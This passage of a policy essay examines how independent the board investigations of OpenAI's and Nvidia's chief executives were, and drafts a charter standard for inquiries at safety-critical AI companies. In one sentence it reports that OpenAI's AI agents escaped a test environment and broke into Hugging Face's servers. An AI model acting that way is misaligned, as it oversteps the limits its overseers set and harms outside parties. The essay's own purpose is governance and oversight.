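The board said its confidence about national security came from "input from senior levels of the United States government". Asking the government was sensible, because intelligence agencies hold evidence that no company could obtain. But not all of the input came from people with an open mind. Trump had publicly called Huang's return critical to American economic security. Huang testified that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

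ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that the Energy Department revoked Huang's security clearance after he resigned. On December 4, when Huang had been back in his job for 11 days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had no plans to restore it. The revocation makes the board's blanket assurance harder to accept without knowing who gave that assurance and what they knew. It does not establish that Huang is a risk, since the department may have seen no need for a departed executive to keep a clearance.

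Delaware judges usually examine a director's ties, but a president can put pressure on directors who have no relationship with him. The closest comparison is Strine's point in the Oracle case that people can lose their impartiality for reasons other than money and friendship. Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its most valuable products, so its directors had good reason to fear offending the president even if none had met him. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, told Huamani and Chan that the idea of an independent board "goes out the window" if a president tells it what to do.

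The committee could reduce the damage by asking the government for a written statement, classified if necessary, of what its agencies had examined. A lawyer with a security clearance could then compare the statement with the evidence Kim collects. The committee should not take an official's word that a question is closed. The board should also recruit at least two new directors who had no part in the vote, give them a majority on a three-member committee, and authorize that committee to decide whether Huang stays.

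### What the companies have published

OpenAI's summary criticizes both sides, which makes it more credible than a statement that simply clears the subject. But it is OpenAI's own account, and WilmerHale did not publicly sign it.

OpenAI also did not publish a finding on the most important question, whether Altman had been candid with the board. The previous board had accused him of not being consistently candid. WilmerHale found that the board had stated its reasons accurately, that trust had broken down, and that his conduct did not require his removal. But a chief executive can mislead directors in ways that justify dismissal without requiring it, so a reader could accept every published finding and still not know whether the accusation was true.

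Two of the former directors who made the accusation, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, seem to have noticed the gap. On the day OpenAI published the summary, they said they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. They did not say what evidence they had given.

Without a report, outsiders have no way to check WilmerHale's review of OpenAI. Defenders of the review are right that the law did not require a formal report, and a careful law firm can reach the correct conclusion and brief its client orally. Memories will have faded since 2023, but WilmerHale probably still has its interview notes and documents, so OpenAI could ask the firm to write up the facts now and let someone without ties to the company publish a summary.

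Nvidia has published no committee findings about Huang, but its December 4 notice to the SEC is more revealing than its press releases. Companies have strong reasons to be accurate in SEC filings, because misleading investors in them can lead to penalties and lawsuits. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, quotes the notice's conclusion that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Senior managers had not reported their relationships as company policy required.

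Nvidia also admitted that it had received earlier reports about a former executive officer and had not passed the outcomes to the right people. Its policy did not specify when staff had to pass them on, even for complaints about executives. Nvidia is now checking whether certain shipments of restricted products in Taiwan complied with American rules.

These admissions are unflattering to Huang, whom the board had praised eleven days earlier, and suggest that someone at Nvidia is doing serious work. Nvidia has not said whether Kim's team, the finance department or the auditors found the weaknesses. Colette Kress, the finance chief, signed the notice and reports to Huang.

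According to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026), Nvidia has so far found no errors in its published financial statements resulting from the weaknesses. But investors can no longer rely on the company's January assessment of its controls. The late quarterly report, which Nvidia planned to file within a five-day extension, may give more detail.

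### Who can check the work

Nobody outside OpenAI with the power to reject WilmerHale's conclusion has reviewed the firm's independence. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have asked for its records while they examined OpenAI's restructuring, but neither has published an assessment of the review. Musk's lawyers questioned people who took part in the events, but the jury never had to judge the investigation. In its letter, the House Oversight Committee asked mainly about Altman's investments.

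Nvidia faces much more scrutiny. The SEC has sent questions, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is asking whether advanced chips or confidential information reached China and whether Nvidia misled investors. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts has called for subpoenas of the directors. Huang was due to testify to the House Intelligence Committee on December 10, but in a classified hearing. Shareholders have also filed several suits in federal court in San Francisco, some of them derivative.

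The Delaware suit is the most likely to produce a ruling on the directors' independence. Because Jennis did not first ask the board to sue, he has to show that at least six of the eleven directors could not have judged such a demand impartially. Huang counts as one, and Coxe, Stevens, Jones, Seawell and Neal would bring the total to exactly six.

Challenging the directors' independence will be difficult. Because Nvidia is listed, directors who meet Nasdaq's criteria can probably claim the heightened presumption in section 144(d)(2), as the directors did in *Ayers v. Foley*. Jennis argues that every director's vote to reinstate Huang "confirms that the board acts at his direction". This argument is weak on its own. Directors can vote for a chief executive because they think he is good at the job, and the argument would disqualify any board that ever supported its leader. Jennis would have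 a stronger case with specific facts about the six, such as what they own with Huang and what they do with him outside work.

If the suit survives, Nvidia could appoint a special litigation committee and eventually ask a judge to dismiss the case. Only then would the company have the burden of proof. None of the ten directors who voted on November 23 would be a safe choice for that committee. The current investigation could provide the committee with documents and interviews, but its new members would have to reach their own conclusions. If Jennis loses at the first stage, the case will end without a ruling on Kim's investigation.

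### An unproven investigation can still be right

OpenAI has not shown that Taylor and Summers were independent of Altman, but that does not mean they were biased or wrong to keep him. Sutskever's testimony suggests that the previous board relied heavily on second-hand evidence, and a fully independent committee might also have kept Altman. Showing that the decision was wrong would require evidence about what Altman did, and Murati's testimony is a better place to start than Taylor's start-up.

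The Nvidia committee has not reached a conclusion. The board reached one when it reinstated Huang, and the evidence may yet support it. But the directors overseeing the inquiry have already backed him, so it can no longer clear him as credibly as it could have before November 23. A finding against him would be easier to believe, because it would embarrass the people who published it.

The table applies the criteria to the public evidence up to December 8, 2026. "Not shown" means the company has not published enough to satisfy a judge who put the burden of proof on it. It does not mean that the investigation was biased or that its conclusion was wrong.

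| Criterion | OpenAI | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Not shown. Taylor and Summers joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, reportedly after close conversation with him. Unknown: who first proposed them | Not shown. Sitting independent directors oversee the inquiry. Unknown: the members' names and who chose them |
| Ties | Not shown. Taylor's start-up reportedly relies on OpenAI's technology. Unknown: how much it depended on OpenAI then, and Summers's earlier dealings with Altman | Not shown. Four directors joined in the 1990s, and the lead independent director comes from Nvidia's longtime law firm. Unknown: which of them are on the committee |
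| Counsel | Partly shown. The committee hired WilmerHale itself. Unknown: the firm's other work for OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft | Partly shown. Huang was to have no part in choosing Wachtell. Unknown: the firm's other clients, and whether it answers to the committee or to all the independent directors |
| Scope | Mostly shown. WilmerHale could add issues of its own. Unknown: which allegations it examined, and how it protected witnesses | Partly shown. The inquiry now covers export controls and other executives. Unknown: whether the committee can remove Huang |
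| Prejudgment | A weakness. The board had rehired Altman before the review began, but the committee declared its confidence only at the end | A serious flaw. The board expressed confidence at the start, then reinstated Huang and vouched for his candour before the inquiry ended |
| Report | Not shown. OpenAI published its own summary, and WilmerHale reportedly wrote no report. Unknown: whether Altman had been candid with the board | Too early to judge. The SEC notice admits failures by senior managers. Unknown: whether the committee will publish a report |
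| Outside review | None of the investigation itself. The Musk trial ended on a question of timing | Under way, through regulators, Congress and shareholder suits. Unknown: whether any court will rule on the directors' independence |

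## A stricter standard for safety-critical AI companies

A bad decision by a special litigation committee harms shareholders. At a safety-critical company, meaning one whose failures can kill or injure people outside it, the decision may harm those people too. If the chief executive of an AI company hides a failed safety test, most of the people at risk own none of its shares, so they did not elect the directors and can't bring a derivative suit. A quiet settlement might satisfy the company, its shareholders and the accused while leaving a dangerous model in use.

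### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware law gives directors a reason to look into safety. Under the *Caremark* rule, which the Delaware Supreme Court later adopted, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a warning system or consciously ignore its warnings. The shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The *Caremark* judge called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on.

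In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the 2019 case over contaminated ice cream, the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim go forward. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical". On the facts alleged, its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. Blue Bell answered that it followed government food rules and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that neither amounted to a system for the board itself to monitor safety.

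Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Two of its 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no way of receiving internal complaints about it. The board did not hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the directors decided to put off their own investigation. Zurn refused to dismiss the claim against the directors, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

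An AI company's board should expect a court to treat safety testing much as these courts treated food and aircraft safety. Directors usually learn about test results mainly from the chief executive, so an accusation that he misled them about tests is also a warning that their monitoring system has failed. Directors who ignore that warning risk personal liability.

But this duty is a weak basis for protecting the public. Directors owe it to the company, so Boeing's insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to pursue their own claims. Shareholders must show bad faith, so a board that commissions a poor inquiry has probably done enough to avoid liability. Courts are also more likely to find a breach when a company has broken a safety law than when it has taken a risk that turned out badly, and few such laws have applied to AI companies. That is changing with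 laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can report the company's violations of the Act to the state's attorney general.

### How accident investigators keep companies at a distance

Aviation separates the people who investigate an accident from the people who may have caused it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Each country must have an investigating authority independent of its aviation regulator, since the regulator may have approved the aircraft or the airline. The authority has sole control of the investigation. It should publish its final report within twelve months if it can, and otherwise issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

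The authority's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. It does not assign blame or liability, and Annex 13 tells countries to keep any court case or disciplinary process separate from the investigation. Countries also restrict the release of witness statements, because pilots and engineers who fear prosecution will say less.

The United States gives this job to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress fully separated from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. The NTSB has a small staff and can't employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so it invites companies and unions to join its investigations as "parties". An aircraft maker, for example, sends engineers to help establish the facts by examining the wreckage and reading the data. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers. They can submit proposed findings, but only NTSB staff write the analysis,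 and the board members vote on the probable cause.

*Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB by the research organisation RAND, warned that parties facing large lawsuits have a strong interest in the outcome and may be unreliable sources of help. The NTSB can punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from its investigation of a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX in flight, after a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details, but Boeing still had to supply documents.

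The investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia was less independent at the start. The shuttle broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts, and within hours NASA convened the Columbia Accident Investigation Board under Harold Gehman, a retired admiral. Critics in Congress and the press objected that NASA had written the board's charter, chosen its members and supplied its staff. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, revised the charter to give the board more control over its work, and the board gained more members from outside government. Gehman also pressed NASA to take managers who had overseen the flight off the teams supporting the inquiry. In August 2003 the board concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the disaster as the foam that damaged the shuttle's wing.

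That finding suggests that an investigation can recover from a bad start if it gains control of its staff and scope early enough. But that investigation also had national attention, whereas an AI company's board could receive a complaint that nobody outside the company knows about, so nobody outside would press it to fix the charter.

AI companies can copy the separation between supplying facts and writing the analysis. But an inquiry into a chief executive has to decide whether he did something wrong, so they can apply the rule against assigning blame only to witnesses. An engineer who admits to skipping a test could then say who asked for the result without losing her job.

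### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their offices. They study models and their risks, and have no mandate to decide whether an executive lied. But the terms they work under are the best current evidence of how much an AI company will let an outsider see and publish.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, and said METR would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic and that the company can't veto their reports. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI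 Tools* (2026).

Sam Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September. Two months later the company chose four organisations for a more limited programme, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published detailed terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
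| Access | Six staff with employee-like access | Six staff for four months, with access limited by topic | Six weeks with selected models, tests and transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about the cuts | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
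| Further limits | Some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover | No findings based on talks with staff unless OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The Apollo terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The other terms come from METR's first published assessment and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

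The right to describe the cuts soon proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the reasoning, but they know how much they are taking on trust, unlike readers of OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review.

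Under another useful term Transluce negotiated, OpenAI can cut material from Transluce's public report, but the complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee, and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

None of these terms would be adequate for an inquiry into an executive. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff can take part, and the subject of an investigation should not have that power. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. NPR also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, saying that no assessor can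 read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its limits may be reasonable for a six-week study of test quality, but in a misconduct inquiry the company would learn who was about to talk.

Evaluators also have their own ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had shaped its process, including its offer of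 a "silent exit option" to participants.

Gyges's criticism matters much more when investigators have to decide whether to believe someone they know than when they take measurements that another team could repeat. METR's openness about its ties wouldn't solve that problem. A board should therefore use its embedded evaluators as witnesses rather than simply ask them to investigate the chief executive. They may be the first outsiders to notice that a test result differs from what the directors heard.

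Funding creates a similar difficulty. Anthropic said evaluators need independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and office space.

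### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators and investigators both depend on employees willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it had investigated and found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

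The researchers gave a different account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's statements about the case had discouraged other staff from speaking freely.

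Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and parts of both could be true. An employee can share something he shouldn't while doing legitimate safety work. OpenAI has an interest in stopping leaks, and a company that could never dismiss a safety researcher would have trouble protecting its secrets. But OpenAI's staff apparently judged the case, and the company has not published the evidence.

OpenAI's written policy forbids retaliation and lets staff report concerns to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. This permission doesn't cover METR, which is a private nonprofit. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, so an employee who talks to METR is safe only if OpenAI later agrees that it had authorised what he shared.

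The policy is also poorly suited to accusations against the chief executive. An investigator in a misconduct case reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and the company may notify its audit committee if the allegation is serious. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, in a process that is "not considered a formal investigation". That process makes sense for a disagreement about how much testing is enough, but much less sense when the complaint is that the decision-maker has given everyone else false information.

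### The draft standard

A company can adopt these nine clauses before anyone is accused. It should put them in its charter rather than in a board resolution, because changing the charter generally takes a shareholder vote. A founder with most of the votes could still remove them, but would have to do so publicly if the company is listed.

1. Triggers. An inquiry begins without a board vote when someone alleges, with specific facts, that a director or senior executive misled the board, a regulator or the public about safety, interfered with a safety test, or punished someone for raising a safety concern. It also begins when the company's technology kills or seriously injures someone, or attacks outsiders' systems, and a leader's decision may have contributed. A lawyer from outside the company reads each complaint and decides within ten working days whether the allegation would qualify if it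 were true. The board appoints this lawyer in advance for a fixed term.

2. Appointment. The charter names an outside body, such as a panel of retired judges, which nominates three people. None of them was a director or employee when the disputed conduct took place. The board appoints them as directors for the length of the inquiry, so that it can give them its full authority over the matter. If the board rejects a nominee, it publishes the reason. The company deposits the estimated cost with a third party on the first day.

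3. Disqualifying ties. A nominee can't serve if she:
   - owns shares or options in the company, other than through a broad index fund;
   - received more than 5% of her income or research budget, in any of the past three years, from the company, the subject, anyone who gained from the conduct, or a funder that any of them controls;
   - holds investments alongside the subject, or in anyone who gained, worth more than 0.5% of her wealth or $1 million, whichever is less;
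   - is related to the subject, has lived with him or been his partner, or worked under him in the past ten years;
   - has publicly taken a position on the accusation.

An investigator can remove a financial tie by selling the asset before she starts, if nothing else connects her to the subject. The outside body reads an account of her weaker ties and can reject her because of their combined effect.

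4. Technical experts. The committee hires its own, and they meet the same limits. Company engineers and experts with ties can explain how systems work, supply records and run tests while the committee's experts watch. They can't read witness statements or draft findings. They can send written comments, which the committee publishes with its report.

5. Counsel. The lawyers accept the engagement terms already set out for such committees, including the freeze on new work for anyone who gained from the conduct.

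6. Witnesses. Employees, contractors and outside evaluators can talk to the committee and give it any document without asking permission, whatever their contracts say. Until a year after the final report, the company can't dismiss, demote or discipline a witness without the written consent of the committee or, once it has disbanded, the outside reviewer. The committee can use a witness's statement against the subject. The company can't use it against the witness unless she knowingly lied or deliberately caused harm.

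7. Interim powers. Within 48 hours the subject loses control over the evidence, the witnesses' jobs and pay, and any decision to release the product in question. The committee can suspend him from everything else, and can halt the product's release. It reviews these measures every 30 days. Until it reports, the company makes no statement about whether the accusation is true.

8. Report. Within 30 days the committee publishes a preliminary report on whether any danger continues. Within six months it publishes a signed final report that answers each allegation separately. The company can ask for redactions to protect security, privacy or trade secrets, but the committee decides. It lists each cut and says whether its conclusions depend on the hidden evidence.

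9. Outside review. A reviewer whom the outside body chooses reads the full report and its records. The committee has to satisfy the reviewer that it was independent and had reasonable grounds for its findings, and the reviewer publishes a signed opinion. If the reviewer rejects the report, the company announces that the accusation remains unresolved. Where an attorney general already has power over the company, as at OpenAI, the full report goes to that office too.

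The first clause would have taken the decision to delay away from Boeing's directors. The 0.5% limit in the third clause matches the low end of the range for Gokul Rajaram's co-investments as a share of his fortune. Those co-investments alone did not disqualify him, so a fixed limit at that level is stricter than Delaware law. The dollar cap matters for billionaires, who could otherwise have tens of millions of dollars invested alongside the person under investigation and still count as independent.

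Under the sixth clause, OpenAI could still have dismissed the three researchers, but if they had been witnesses in an inquiry, it would first have had to present its evidence to somebody other than the person under investigation. A company with clear evidence of a damaging leak should be able to get consent quickly, and could cut off the employee's access to sensitive files while it waited.

### An invented complaint

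Suppose an AI company's chief executive told the board at an April meeting that a new model had passed all 40 tests of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The company released the model and, two weeks after the meeting, raised $8 billion, partly from its cloud supplier. In June, a test engineer complains that her team had run only 31 of the tests before the meeting and that the model had failed four of them. She attaches the test log and a chat message in which a colleague told the chief executive about the failures.

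The outside lawyer doesn't need to decide whether she is telling the truth. The allegation is specific, and it would qualify if true, so the inquiry begins. The chief executive loses his authority over the engineer's team and the test records the same week. Clause 2 rules out every director who attended the April meeting as an investigator. The outside body considers three candidates:

| | Professor of machine learning | Start-up investor | Retired airline safety chief |
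|---|---|---|---|
| Main tie | A foundation that the chief executive chairs pays $600,000 of her lab's $2.4 million annual budget | Owns stakes worth $900,000 in 12 start-ups that the chief executive also backed | Owns $50,000 of the cloud supplier's shares |
| Size of the tie | 25% of her research budget | 1.5% of his $60 million wealth | 2% of her $2.5 million wealth |
| Other ties | Wrote two papers with the chief executive, the last nine years ago | None | The company paid her $6,000 for a talk last year, 4% of her $150,000 income |
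| Limit | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% for the shares, 5% for the fee |
| Result | Excluded | Excluded | Can serve if she sells the shares |

The professor knows the most about such tests, and a board would probably choose her first. But the chief executive could cut her lab's budget by a quarter. She can still explain the tests to the committee on the record, as an aircraft maker's engineer does for the NTSB.

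The investor might offer to sell his stakes too. That would remove only part of the tie, because shares in private start-ups are hard to sell quickly and the chief executive could still invite him into the next deal. The retired safety chief can sell her listed shares in a day, and nothing else connects her to the supplier. Her speaking fee, at 4%, is below the limit but close to it, so the outside body should ask who invited her and whether she hopes to speak there again. If her answers raise no concerns, she can serve, and the committee publishes the fee.

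Only one of the three qualifies, so the outside body has to find two more. A retired judge and a former hospital finance chief would do, since the main questions are about records and honesty. The committee then hires testing specialists, perhaps from a publicly funded university group, to repeat all 40 tests.

If the model now passes every test, that would be good news about the danger, but it wouldn't clear the chief executive, who may still have told the board something he knew was false. Suppose instead that the log supports the engineer, but the committee finds an email the chief executive sent to the directors the night before the meeting, explaining the four failures and the nine tests still to run. Then the main accusation fails, and the report should say so plainly. The committee might still criticise the directors for allowing the release, and that finding would matter more to the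 public than whether the chief executive had lied.

### Objections

AI companies may object that too few people understand their models well enough to judge them, and that nearly all of those people have ties. The objection is fair on scientific questions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. If experts can't agree on whether a model is safe, three outsiders won't settle it in six months. But the committee in the example only had to decide whether the chief executive's account matched the records he had seen, and an accountant could do most of that. The objection is stronger when he is accused of exaggerating a model's safety in general terms. The committee should then ask whether he hid disagreement among his own staff, and leave the scientific dispute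 open.

Secrecy is a better reason to redact a report than to withhold it. Details of a model's failed biological weapons tests could help an attacker, and outsiders don't need them to find out whether the board was told the truth. The committee could report that the model failed four tests without describing them. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic with much heavier redactions because they concerned the company's most sensitive research. Cotra thinks it unwise to base safety standards on judgments that nobody else can examine, and a report with its central evidence removed raises the same concern. Clause 9 reduces the problem by giving someone outside the company the full version, but the public still has to trust that reviewer.

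The cost would be modest for a large company. At an assumed average of $1,000 an hour, a 6,300-hour inquiry like the one at Baker Hughes would cost $6.3 million, or about 0.08% of the funding round in the example. A start-up with 30 employees couldn't afford that, and it might not find three qualified strangers to join its board. Small companies could share a standing panel and pay into a common fund, which would also make the investigators less dependent on any one company.

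Rivals, investors betting on a fall in the share price and angry former employees could misuse the triggers. The screening lawyer would stop vague complaints but not specific false ones. The committee should therefore start with the records, since checking a test log can disprove a fabricated story within days. If the records disprove the story, the committee should close the inquiry with a short public explanation. The ban on company statements is harder on an innocent executive, because for up to six months he may face rumours that his own board isn't allowed to deny. He can still defend himself in public, but that helps him little, which is a good reason to hold the committee to its deadlines. The subject could also use the process against his accuser by alleging that she leaked documents. The same committee should decide that complaint, so that he can't use the company's security staff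 against her.

Companies worry most about delay, because an AI company may release several models in the time an inquiry takes. The 30-day preliminary report covers the most urgent question first, and Annex 13 sets the same deadline for preliminary reports on serious air accidents. Six months for the rest is ambitious, since Coinbase's committee took ten months to investigate share sales that were already years old. A committee that needs longer should publish what it has established and what it still has to investigate, rather than rush its findings on the chief executive.

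A long suspension can also do real damage. Clause 7 lets a board in Nvidia's position avoid choosing between losing its leader and clearing him early. He could run sales, hiring and research while someone else controls the evidence and the release of the disputed product. At a small company whose chief executive is also its head of safety, splitting the job this way may be impossible, and the committee would have to suspend him completely.
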